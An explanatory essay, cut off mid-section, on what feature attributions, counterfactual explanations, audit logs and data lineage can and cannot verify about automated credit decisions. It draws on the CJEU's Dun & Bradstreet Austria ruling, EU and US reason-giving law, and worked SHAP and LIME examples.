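# What explanations, audit logs and data-provenance tools can verify about AI decisions, compared with interpretability

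## What is there to verify about an AI decision?

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use AI systems to score people and to make or help make decisions about them. Few outsiders can see how such a system reached a particular result, and often the staff who run it cannot either. Software companies and researchers have therefore built tools that provide evidence about individual decisions by explaining an output, recording what the system did, or tracing the data that went into it. A separate branch of research, mechanistic interpretability, studies the computation inside the model. European and American law requires many organisations to give people reasons for automated decisions, so it matters whether anyone can check that those reasons are true.

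### The case of CK

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer, known in the court papers as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated CK's creditworthiness as insufficient. The dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what a company must tell a person about such a decision.

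CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. D&B had already sent CK a score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. It challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had not told CK enough for her to understand how it had produced the score. The decision became final, but D&B supplied nothing further. The City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, declined to enforce the decision, saying D&B had already met its obligation. CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

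That court saw clear indications that the information D&B had given CK was false, which was a more serious problem than a thin explanation. The information, including the score, showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had treated her as not creditworthy, even for 10 euros a month.

The court appointed an expert to work out what D&B would have to disclose. The expert concluded that it would have to disclose at least the personal data it had turned into scoring factors (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data earn the same value. With these, CK could have found the interval that her age or address falls into, read off the value, put the values into the formula and compared the result with her score.

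The expert also wanted D&B to hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule, covering the six months before and the six months after CK's own, so that she could verify the rest. Her reason was presumably that a company could mislead a customer with a false formula that gives one known score. Making a false formula fit a year of scores is much harder, provided that the checker also has the inputs behind them. Those inputs are other people's personal data, so the Vienna court asked whether an authority or a court might look at them in the customer's place. It also warned that if nobody could verify the information, any company could supply incorrect information and the right of access would be useless.

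On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, so the main item on the expert's list would not have satisfied the duty by itself. The company must still give an explanation when the mechanism is complex. The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. The judgment requires that she be able to understand which of her data the system used. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment*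 (2025), adds "and how they have been used".

On verification the ruling is narrower than the question. The Vienna court had asked outright whether information counts as meaningful only if the recipient can determine whether the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice of the EU answered by restating the duty to explain the procedure actually applied, and did not adopt that test. It dealt with accuracy piece by piece:

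- The right to check that one's personal data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give access to the data themselves, and not from the right to an explanation.
- If the contradiction arose because D&B never gave CK the profile it had prepared for the phone operator, she can obtain that profile through the right of access.
- If the two results did differ, D&B must explain the difference, and must explain how it reached the one that counted against her.

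Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, who advises the Court of Justice of the EU before it rules, had gone further in his September 2024 opinion. He thought the information must be complete enough for the person to verify its accuracy and "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He did not think this required disclosing the algorithm, which most people could not understand. The judgment adopts several other points of his opinion but does not repeat the verification requirement.

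A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must still give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling therefore bars provisions like Austria's, which generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court should use its fuller access to check that the company's explanation is accurate. The Court of Justice of the EU told the authority or court to balance the interests but set out no procedure for auditing the explanation.

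CK thus has a right to a true explanation but no very clear way to check whether the one she receives is true. The contradiction in her case came to light because D&B reported a very good score even though she had been refused. If D&B's account had been equally inaccurate but consistent with the refusal, nobody would have had an obvious reason to doubt it.

### Five questions

CK's dispute ran together several matters of fact that call for different evidence. An invented case, which will serve as the example from here on, makes it easier to keep them apart. A person with a low income and high debts applies for a loan. The lender's model gives the application a score below the lender's cut-off, and the lender refuses. Someone who wants to verify the decision could ask:

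1. What happened? This covers which application came in, what score came out, when, and whether a person or a program then refused the loan.
2. Which model ran? The lender may keep several versions, and may have replaced one of them the week before.
3. Which data reached it? The debt figure may have come from a credit bureau, and may include a loan that the applicant has since repaid.
4. Which inputs changed the result? Perhaps a higher income would have brought the score above the cut-off, or perhaps the debts would have sunk the application at any income.
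5. What did the model compute inside? It may have combined income and debt into something like a ratio, or treated the applicant's address as a stand-in for wealth.

A correct answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. D&B's remark about equal weighting concerned how the inputs counted. The doubt was about whether the calculation it described had produced the result that the phone operator acted on, and no detail about the weights could settle that. The expert's formula would have shown almost completely how D&B's scoring rule worked, because in a small scoring rule the formula is the computation. But someone who has every number in a large neural network still has to work out what those numbers do.

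Even if the applicant gets full and true answers to all five questions, she still does not know whether the refusal was right. She might have repaid the loan, and a correct account of how the model scored her does not show that the score was a good prediction or that the lender set a sensible cut-off.

She also doesn't know whether the refusal was lawful. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company may make a significant decision about someone by automated means alone only if a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Those facts lie outside the model. The law can also change while the facts stay the same. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that an American rule in force since 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test" from the federal regulation on credit discrimination. Under that test,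 a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that fell more heavily on a protected group. Two refusals a week apart, one before the rule took effect and one after, could have identical logs, models, data and scores but differ in whether they were lawful under the regulation.

### The tools, and the access they need

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterward, without changing the model. It addresses which inputs changed the result. One common form, the feature attribution, gives each input a number for its contribution relative to some reference input. Another, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, for example that the same application would have passed with half the debt. An *explainability layer* is software that a company places around a deployed model to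 routinely attach post-hoc explanations to its outputs, so that every applicant's decision has one. Any of these explanations can lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually determined the output. Because the explanation comes from a method outside the model, a mismatch can go unnoticed.

An *audit log*, a time-ordered record of a system's inputs, outputs, actions and approvals, is the natural evidence for what happened. In CK's case, a reliable log of what D&B sent to the operator and what it sent to CK would have helped considerably. A log entry may also name the model version, but that name is only a label the company's own software wrote. An attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software and model it was running, would be stronger evidence of which model ran.

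*Data lineage* is a map of where data came from, how it changed on the way and which systems received it, so it can help establish which data reached the model. An auditor might learn from it that the applicant's debt figure came from a credit bureau's file and was three months old, but would not learn whether the model gave the figure any weight.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. Researchers study activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input, and try to establish what they represent and how they lead to the output. The other tools do not examine these internal computations.

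The access a company grants also affects what a person can check. With *black-box access*, a person can only submit inputs to the model and see its outputs. This is enough for a rerun test, which runs the same model again with one part of the input changed to see whether the output changes. With *white-box access*, which mechanistic interpretability requires, a person can also read the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations.

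CK had neither kind of access. She had one score and a short explanation, and could not run other data through D&B's system to see what score it would produce. The expert's list would have given her something close to white-box access to a simple model. Under the judgment, a customer is entitled to a plain-language explanation, while a regulator or judge may see the protected material behind it. Customers may therefore be the least able to look for errors, even though they have the strongest interest in finding them.

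### Duties to give reasons

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the provision in CK's case, covers at least fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a program refuses the loan with no human involvement, the applicant can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing.

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, with one category of systems excepted. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the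 procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it may matter most where the GDPR's right is weakest, for example where a loan officer looks at the score and then makes the decision.

It is harder to say when Article 86 will start to matter in practice, because the EU has changed the Act's timetable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), postpones the rules on which systems count as high-risk, what requirements those systems must meet (including logging), and what their providers and users must do. For the uses listed in Annex III, the date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These uses include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety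 law, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay is due to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). On that reading, the right already exists. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The amending text does not resolve whether the right covers credit scoring before then. It also contains a generous exemption for older systems. If a lender's model is in service before the December 2027 date, the Act will apply to its operators, as operators of a high-risk system, only if the model's design changes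 significantly afterwards. Systems for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

In the United States, the duty comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The rule, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires the principal reasons. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

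The Bureau has withdrawn its guidance on what this means for AI. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions made by complex algorithms. When it issued a second circular a year later, the CFPB (2023) summarized the first as requiring lenders to give specific reasons even if they use black-box models that make the reasons difficult to identify. It added that lenders may not just tick boxes on a sample form if the reasons this gives the applicant are inaccurate. The Bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on 12 May 2025 in a Federal Register (2025) notice. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" while it continues its review, and announced that it is cutting back its own enforcement.

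The binding rule, Regulation B, is a separate document and remains in effect. The three changes to it that Cooley lists for 2026 do not change the duty to give reasons, and a copy on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 24 August 2026, still contains the sample refusal notices.

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, is the most exact guidance remaining. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". According to the comment, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

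The lender can also choose how to pick the reasons. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The two methods can rank the factors differently. Suppose the loan applicant earns 20 points for income and 15 for debt. If people near the pass mark average 30 and 32, she falls short by 10 on income and 17 on debt, so debt comes first. If all applicants average 45 and 35, the shortfalls are 25 and 20, so income comes first. With only two factors, both would appear on the notice, but with dozens, the two methods could produce different lists of four, each acceptable under the interpretation. Neither list would show her whether a higher income would have got her the loan, which is close to what the Court of Justice of the EU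 suggested telling CK.

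## What does a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation establish?

The lender in the invented case could give its reasons as a feature attribution, or tell the applicant what change would have got her the loan. To compare the two, suppose the lender's model predicts an applicant's risk of default from only two inputs, whether her income is low and whether her debts are high. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is 0.50 or above.

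| Low income | High debt | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | Loan |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | Loan |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | Loan |
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 | Refusal |

The applicant has both low income and high debt. Low income alone adds 0.20 to the risk and high debt alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.60, so half of the increase, 0.30, comes from the combination. A feature attribution has to give each input one number, and nothing in the model determines how to divide that 0.30 between the two inputs.

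### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Their idea was that a complex model may behave simply near one input, even if no simple description fits it everywhere. LIME works as follows:

1. Describe the input as a set of parts that a person can understand, such as the words in a message, each either present or absent.
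2. Make many altered copies of the input by switching off parts at random.
3. Run the original model on each copy and record its output.
4. Make the copies that most resemble the original input count for more.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

This method requires only black-box access, and it can uncover faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

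The loan model has only four possible inputs, so the fit is easy to do by hand. If all four count equally, the best coefficients are 0.35 for low income and 0.25 for high debt. LIME would normally give less weight to the application with neither problem, because it resembles the refused one least. As that weight shrinks toward zero, the coefficients approach 0.50 and 0.40. These match the fall in risk when someone corrects one problem and leaves the other, but they imply a risk of −0.20 for an applicant with neither. Two people could therefore run LIME correctly on the same refusal and report different numbers if they chose neighbourhoods of different widths.

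Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this simple form. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. When used to explain a model, it divides the model's output among the input features. The calculation starts from a reference input and replaces its values with the applicant's, one feature at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from replacing that feature, taken over all possible orders.

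The reference is an applicant with neither problem, whose risk is 0.10. If income changes first, the risk rises to 0.30, and changing debt then raises it to 0.70. If debt changes first, the risk rises to 0.20, and changing income then raises it to 0.70. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35 and debt contributes (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25. Together they account for 0.60, the whole difference in risk between the applicant and the reference.

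For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, and s is the number of features in S. The sum runs over every such set. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest count as absent. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, the fraction is always one half.

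Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula. They showed that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values have three properties:

- The attributions add up to the model's output, counting from a base value.
- A feature that is absent gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

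"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" showed that a LIME-style fit produces Shapley values if it weights the altered copies of the input in a particular way. This is useful because the exact calculation covers every subset of the features, more than a billion for a model with 30, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

The uniqueness result establishes how to average, but not what v(S) should be, that is, what it means for a feature to be absent. It therefore doesn't settle which attribution is correct. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that researchers had defined absence in so many ways, with such different results, that the uniqueness result was "meaningless".

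Even with the reference settled, the attributions don't establish which factor the applicant needs to change or how much a change would lower her risk. Income ranks above debt, but correcting either one alone would reverse the refusal. Correcting her income would lower the risk from 0.70 to 0.20, and correcting her debts would lower it to 0.30. Nor can she find the effect of correcting her income by subtracting its attribution of 0.35 from 0.70, which gives 0.35 rather than 0.20. The knowledge base of *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a conversational system meant to correct misreadings of attributions, includes a warning that a SHAP chart "does not predict what happens if you change your factors".

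Whether 0.35 and 0.25 are faithful therefore depends on the test. They are better than LIME's 0.50 and 0.40 if the test is whether the attributions add up to the gap of 0.60, but LIME's are better if the test is to correct one feature at a time and compare the results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that such conflicts arise because the requirement to be faithful is incomplete. Someone still has to specify what the explanation is supposed to mean about the model, which comparisons test that, and how to combine their results.

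### Choosing the reference

If the same applicant is instead compared with someone who has a low income but no high debt, and whose predicted risk is 0.30, income's share falls to 0 because their incomes are alike. Debt's share is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The model, the application and the refusal haven't changed, and the attributions still add up exactly to the gap, so an exact sum is no evidence that the reference was sensible. Both attributions are true, but the first explains why she scored worse than someone with neither problem, and the second explains why she scored worse than a low earner without high debt.

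Lenders often compare an applicant with a group rather than with one person. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that the attribution is then the average of the attributions against each member. Suppose some members of the group have neither problem and the rest have only a low income. Income ranks first if the low earners make up less than a fifth of the group, and debt ranks first if they make up more.

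The same thing can happen with American refusal notices. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes using Shapley values measured against a reference for these notices. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit-bureau records and examined a refused applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap. When they compared the applicant with people who had passed despite delinquency histories more like the applicant's, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most.

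Changing the comparison group can change some attributions without changing the leading reason. Merrick and Taly explained why a model trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club would reject a high-income borrower. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first whether they compared the borrower with all applications or only with accepted ones. But credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00 in the comparison with all applications, and 0.02 or 0.03 in the comparison with accepted ones. Someone who saw only the first comparison would have thought these three factors were irrelevant.

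Averaging over a group can also hide a feature's importance. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Its average attribution was still close to zero, because the positive and negative attributions cancelled out.

### Removing a feature

Most models need a value for every input, so nobody can simply delete the applicant's income and run the model again. Something has to take its place. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in what that is. Three of the main approaches are:

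| What replaces an absent feature | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The value from one fixed reference | The result depends heavily on the reference |
| Values from other people, whatever the applicant's remaining details | The mixed record may be impossible |
| Values from people who share the applicant's remaining details | A feature the model never uses can get credit |

Merrick and Taly illustrate the last drawback with an invented hiring model that recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. In the data, 90% of applicants are men and every good lifter is a man. Learning either that an applicant is a man or that he lifts well therefore raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. If absent values come from similar applicants, sex and lifting each get an attribution of 0.05, and an auditor looking for discrimination would think that the model relied on both equally. If absent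 values come from all applicants, sex gets 0.10 and lifting gets 0.

The problem also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features. Drawing replacement values from similar patients gave non-zero attributions to the other seven as well. To verify what a model does, it seems safer to choose replacement values without matching them to the other features.

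The drawback is that the model's response to impossible inputs affects the explanation. Suppose the lender's model also used the ratio of debt to income. An applicant who earns 20,000 euros and owes 15,000 has a ratio of 0.75. If the software raises her income to 50,000 but leaves her debt and the ratio unchanged, it creates an applicant whose ratio should be 0.30 but is still 0.75. No such person can exist, so the lender has no reason to care what the model predicts for one. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by changing linked fields together. They treat credit balance, credit limit and utilization (the balance divided by the limit) as one block.

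El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, studied impossible inputs in models that detect attacks on computer networks. A network record is impossible if, for example, its maximum value is smaller than its mean. They proved that if an explanation method queries only valid records, two models that respond identically to valid records get identical explanations. If the method also queries impossible records, two models that never differ in real use can get different explanations. The researchers also modified LIME to query only valid records, and its score on a common test of faithfulness changed sign in five of 12 comparisons. They had also changed how LIME drew its samples, so impossible records may not account for all of the difference.

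With text, someone must also decide what counts as a feature. Language models process tokens, which are often fragments of words. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) gives the example of a blood pressure reading, 68/40, which can be split into several tokens. The models in the study split text in three incompatible ways, so Delaunay attributes by whole words. To remove a word, one can either delete it, which keeps the text natural but shifts the words after it, or replace it with a placeholder, which keeps every position but may be a symbol that was absent from the model's training data.

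The scale of the output also affects how important a feature looks. Delaunay describes a model that is almost certain of its answer because of two redundant cues. Removing one cue lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, which makes the cue look unimportant. On the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability), the same change is a large drop, from 4.5 to 2.8.

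People who see only the finished chart have little chance of noticing any of these choices. In a study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with different versions of the Shapley value or with no explanation. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate. Several made the reviewers more confident, and three of those raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half.

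A correctly calculated attribution is thus a true statement about the model relative to a reference. Without the reference it is not a statement that anyone can check, since "income 0.35, debt 0.25" and "income 0, debt 0.40" are both true of the same refusal. An organisation that issues an attribution should therefore disclose with it:

- the model version, the output it explains and the scale of that output;
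- the reference input, or the group of references and the rule for choosing them;
- what replaced absent features, and which features moved together;
- the number of samples and the margin of error, if it estimated the values, and for LIME also the width of the neighbourhood.

Someone with this information and black-box access to the same model could repeat the calculation. If the references are real applicants, repeating it requires other people's personal data, which was also the obstacle to checking D&B's formula in CK's case.

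### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, rather than dividing up the score. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it as a way for companies to explain decisions without conveying the model's internal logic. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. By the paper's definition, all other variables stay constant.

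To find a counterfactual, software leaves the model as it is and searches for an altered input x′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, y′ is the desired output, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the real input and the altered one. λ sets how heavily missing the desired output counts, and the software raises it until the output is close enough. Wachter and her co-authors suggest measuring distance by adding up the changes to all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. This tends to leave most features unchanged, so the result is short enough to read. Starting the search from several random points can produce different counterfactuals.

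The choice of distance measure affects a counterfactual much as the choice of reference affects an attribution. In one test, a model predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, coded as 0 or 1. With a simple distance measure, the search proposed changing race to 0.3 or −1.0. With race restricted to 0 or 1, it proposed a grade average of −1.6 for one student. Scaling the distance to each feature's variation solved the problem with the grades, and the counterfactuals then mostly changed the exam score.

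The loan applicant would have got the loan with either a higher income or lower debts. Her predicted risk would have been 0.20 with the higher income and her present debts, and 0.30 with the lower debts and her present income. Each counterfactual takes a single rerun test to confirm, and each shows that the change would have been enough, which the Shapley ranking did not show.

A counterfactual explanation verifies only how the model responds to the change it describes. If a lender's explanation mentions only income, the applicant cannot infer that her debts were irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part in the prediction. In their example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed race as well as exam score, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race.

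A counterfactual also does not show that the person can make the change. The applicant may have no way to earn more. If she found a better-paid job, her length of employment would go back to zero, and a model that used it might refuse her again. The method does not model such connections between variables. The paper that proposed the method defends this partly on the ground that an accurate causal model is extremely difficult to build and to explain to the public. It also points out that checking for errors in the data, an important use of counterfactuals, does not need a causal model. If the applicant's debt figure includes a loan that she has already repaid, correcting the figure changes that input and may leave all the others as they were. The counterfactual then shows directly whether the error caused the refusal. It is weaker as advice about the future, because the lender may have replaced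 the model by the time she applies again.

A counterfactual explanation also does not show that the change would alter the real outcome, in this case whether the applicant repays. Responsible AI in Finance's *What's Wrong with Post-hoc XAI Methods for Loan Approval Systems?* gives the example of a model that treats a premium bank account as a sign of low risk because people who have one rarely default. The account is probably a proxy for wealth, so an applicant who opened one might get a better score without becoming more likely to repay.

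Attributions also describe the model rather than the data, and even researchers overlook this. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. In simulations with known relationships, the explanations often failed to match them, sometimes even in direction. One reason is that SHAP measures the effect of differing from the average. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's SHAP value as its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the mean. If a higher income raises a score, everyone with a below-average income gets a negative attribution for income. A reader who reads the sign as the direction of the effect will conclude that a higher income lowers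 the score.

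## Why can a correct explanation still mislead an auditor?

Lenders retrain their models from time to time, and a retrained model can make the same decisions while weighing the inputs differently. Suppose the lender in the invented case retrains its model on the same records, so that only the random choices in training differ.

| Low income | High debt | Risk, first model | Risk, retrained model | Decision by both |
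|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | 0.10 | Loan |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | 0.20 | Loan |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | 0.30 | Loan |
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 | Refusal |

Both models lend to the same people. But the applicant's Shapley values, measured against someone with neither problem, are 0.35 for income and 0.25 for debt in the first model, and the reverse in the second. An auditor would correctly report income as the main factor in the first model and debt in the second.

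A swap like this is more likely when low income and high debt are correlated. Most applicants then have both problems or neither, so the records contain few people whose repayments could show which problem matters more, and chance can determine which one the model weights more heavily.

### Rankings and retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

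- Faithful: whenever a model's attribution for one feature is larger than for another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

To prove this, suppose training can produce one model with a larger attribution for income and another with a larger attribution for debt. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models. If income comes first, the ranking is unfaithful to the second model. Putting debt first makes it unfaithful to the first model instead. Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

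"Faithful" here means only that the ranking follows the attributions, which may not match what determined the output.

The result requires that either feature could rank above the other. In practice, the two features must therefore be about equally important as well as correlated, although the paper's subtitle presents the result as a consequence of correlation. In a set of 32,581 Lending Club loans, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed between retrained models 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

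Caraker and colleagues tested how common this is on 77 public datasets. They trained 20 models on each with XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, and ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP value. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least three of the 20 models ranked the same pair of correlated features in the opposite order from the rest. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

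The researchers call 68% conservative because a pair with a true disagreement rate of 10% would meet the standard only about a third of the time. However, a dataset counts as unstable if a single pair meets the standard, and large datasets have many pairs. By the paper's calculation, a pair with a true rate of only 5% meets the standard by chance 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 30 such pairs would count as unstable about 90% of the time if the pairs were independent. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common, but it doesn't show that most of the ranking is unreliable in 68% of datasets.

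The proposed remedy leaves some pairs of features unranked. The lender trains at least 25 models, averages each feature's attributions over them, and reports a tie when the gap between two features is too small to distinguish from chance. In one simulation, this reduced the rate at which pairs changed order from 16–19% to below 4%. Some pairs need many more models, such as the two tumour measurements, which still changed order 29.8% of the time after averaging over 25 models. The paper's formula calls for about 120.

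### One model, other models and the world

For the two models in the table, the averages are 0.30 for income and 0.30 for debt. This tie reasonably summarizes what such models learn from these records, but it is not the attribution of either model. The applicant wants to know about the model that refused her, and for that model 0.35 and 0.25 remain correct even if a later model has different attributions. Caraker and colleagues accept that a single-model ranking "is not wrong" about its own model, but write that it may not replicate.

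Some explanations also remain correct after retraining. Under either model, the applicant would have got the loan with a higher income or with lower debts, so both counterfactual explanations still hold even though the ranking has changed.

Because retraining can change the explanation, an auditor can't conclude from the first model alone that lenders' models generally rely more on income, or that income matters more for repayment. The auditor also can't assume that a finding from January holds for the model the lender is using in March.

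Caraker and colleagues overlook this distinction when they discuss discrimination. Suppose an auditor uses SHAP to check whether a model relies on postcode, which can act as a stand-in for race, and postcode and income are correlated and similarly important. They call the result a coin flip, because training could have produced a model that relies more on either one. But two auditors who reach opposite conclusions can both be right if the first audited a model that relies more on postcode and the second audited one that relies more on income, and only the first audit is relevant to people whom the first model refused.

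Their advice on American refusal notices has a related problem. They simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% would have received a different top reason depending on the model. They suggest taking the reasons from an average across the models, but a refusal notice has to describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If only one of the 25 models scored the applicant, the average could rank highly a factor that this model hardly used.

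*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, where staff give their own views, also confuses a feature's importance in the model with its importance in the world. They created data with 50 features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so they knew each feature's true importance. They then fitted four kinds of model, applied four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, and repeated the exercise 500 times. With independent features, the methods' rankings matched the true one almost perfectly (a score of 1 means identical order). With correlated features, typical agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. The correlations were mostly mild, with a median of about 0.20.

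These results are strong evidence against using attributions to learn what drives defaults. They are weaker evidence about whether the explanations describe the models correctly, because the researchers compared the rankings with the process that generated the data, not with the fitted models. If a model had learned to rely on the wrong one of two correlated features, an accurate explanation of it would have counted as a failure.

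### What attributions can miss in a single model

Even an auditor who cares only about the model that made the decision can't infer everything about it from an attribution. Suppose a model predicts an applicant's risk from income alone. The applicant earns 30,000 euros and has a risk of 0.70, while the reference person earns 60,000 and has a risk of 0.10, so income gets an attribution of 0.60. With a single feature, the attribution depends only on these two outputs. It is the same whether the risk falls steadily between the two incomes or first climbs to 0.80 at 35,000. Earning 5,000 euros more would lower the applicant's predicted risk in the first case but increase it in the second.

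Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the references. And if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also assumes that:

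- the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value;
- some of the references lie outside the range of values that the auditor is asking about;
- the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another way outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

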